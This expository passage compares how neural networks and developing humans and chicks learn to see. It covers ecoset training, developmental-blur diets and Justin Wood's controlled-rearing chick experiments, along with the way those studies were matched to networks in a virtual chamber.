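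Researchers trained several copies of AlexNet and of vNet, a network whose layers take in progressively larger parts of the picture, as areas of the human visual system do. With both architectures, the networks trained on ecoset predicted activity in people's higher visual areas and people's judgements better than those trained on ImageNet. The tests used two sets of brain scans and one set of behavioural data, with 1,292 pictures in all.

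The comparison used the same architecture for both diets, so it meets the first half of the rule. Part of the difference between these networks and the human brain came from the choice of photographs. The rest could have many causes, since the networks, unlike children, still learned from labelled static pictures.

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. For *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu and others combined decades of measurements into a timetable of how sight improves up to adulthood. They then degraded a network's training pictures to follow the timetable, so that early pictures looked as they would to a young infant and later ones became clear.

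Networks trained this way relied on shape more than any previously reported networks. They were also better at recognising simple shapes against cluttered backgrounds and more robust to distortions and adversarial changes. In Geirhos's test, ordinary networks had relied on shape far less than people did. By the rule, much of that gap was due to how the pictures were presented during training, rather than to an inability of the architecture to use shape. Unlike Geirhos's repainted photographs, this diet resembles something people experience.

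It is debatable, though, whether blur belongs to the diet, since it comes from the baby's immature eyes and brain rather than its surroundings. Lu's networks received signals already filtered as an infant's would be, so the experimenters had moved part of the learner into the training data. Someone who counts the eye as part of the architecture could credit the same result to an architecture that matures on a timetable. Both explanations lead to the same predictions about this network, but only the one based on diet attributes the result to the baby's surroundings.

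*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) separates several of these ingredients. Its networks learned from unlabelled videos of objects under three diets, in which colour improved, sharpness improved, or the view changed smoothly over time. Each diet made the networks more robust to corrupted pictures, and so did the combination. Smooth change over time comes from the world, since objects don't jump about between glances, so at least that part of the benefit is due to the diet on either description.

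### Chicks in a virtual room

Researchers can record only part of what a human baby sees, and the baby already has months of experience by the time anyone attaches a camera. Justin Wood's group avoids both problems by studying chicks. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parents, so an experimenter can control everything they see from the start.

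Each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with two display screens. The screens showed a single object turning through a limited range of angles, and the chamber contained no other objects. Chicks *imprint*, meaning they become attached to something they see early in life and stay close to it. The researchers could therefore test recognition by seeing which screen the chicks approached, without training or rewarding them.

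*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a demanding version of this test. One screen showed the familiar object from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour from the angle the chick was used to. A chick that had memorised only one view of the familiar object could easily go to the wrong screen. Most chicks chose the familiar object.

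To give networks the same diet as the chicks, the group rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what an artificial chick would see as it moved around. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) trained convolutional networks on these pictures, without labels, in each of the chicks' four conditions (one of two objects, seen from one of two ranges of angles). *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) did the same with transformers, using 80,000 pictures per condition and a training objective that treats views close together in time as similar. Both kinds of network learned to recognise the objects from new angles.

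These experiments come closest to giving an animal and a machine the same diet. The chick has seen nothing before it enters the chamber, the network starts with random weights, and both then see the same object from the same angles. On this task, the network's apparent need for far more data than a newborn animal came largely from comparing unlike diets. Many people had compared the thousands or millions of labelled photographs that networks usually learn from with the one object a chick needs, but one object supplies a great many examples, as with Buckner's infant and the new toy.

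The networks' training still differed from the chicks' experience. At ten pictures a second, 80,000 pictures amount to a little over two hours of looking, far less than a chick gets, but the convolutional networks went through their pictures 500 times. The tests differed too. The researchers tested each network by training a simple classifier on its internal signals, with labels for both objects. The chicks received no labels and had to act on what they saw. A network could therefore pass if its internal signals contained the right information, even if it never used that information.

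The artificial chick that collected the pictures also wandered at random, whereas a real chick chooses where to go. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* removed this difference by letting artificial agents choose their own movements in the virtual chamber. The agents received a curiosity-based reward for exploring. They developed a preference for their object, much as chicks do, but most recognised it only from familiar angles, and they differed more from one another than the chicks did.

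The difference between chicks and machines returned when the machines explored for themselves, as the chicks did, instead of receiving a ready-made set of pictures. The room and the object were the same, so they can't explain it. The cause may be the agents' architecture, the reward for curiosity, or the views they collected, because an agent that moves differently from a chick sees different views. Wood's group could narrow this down by training one of the successful transformers on the pictures that an unsuccessful agent had gathered. If the transformer still recognised the object from new angles, the pictures would have been good enough, and the agent's failure would be due to how it learned from them.
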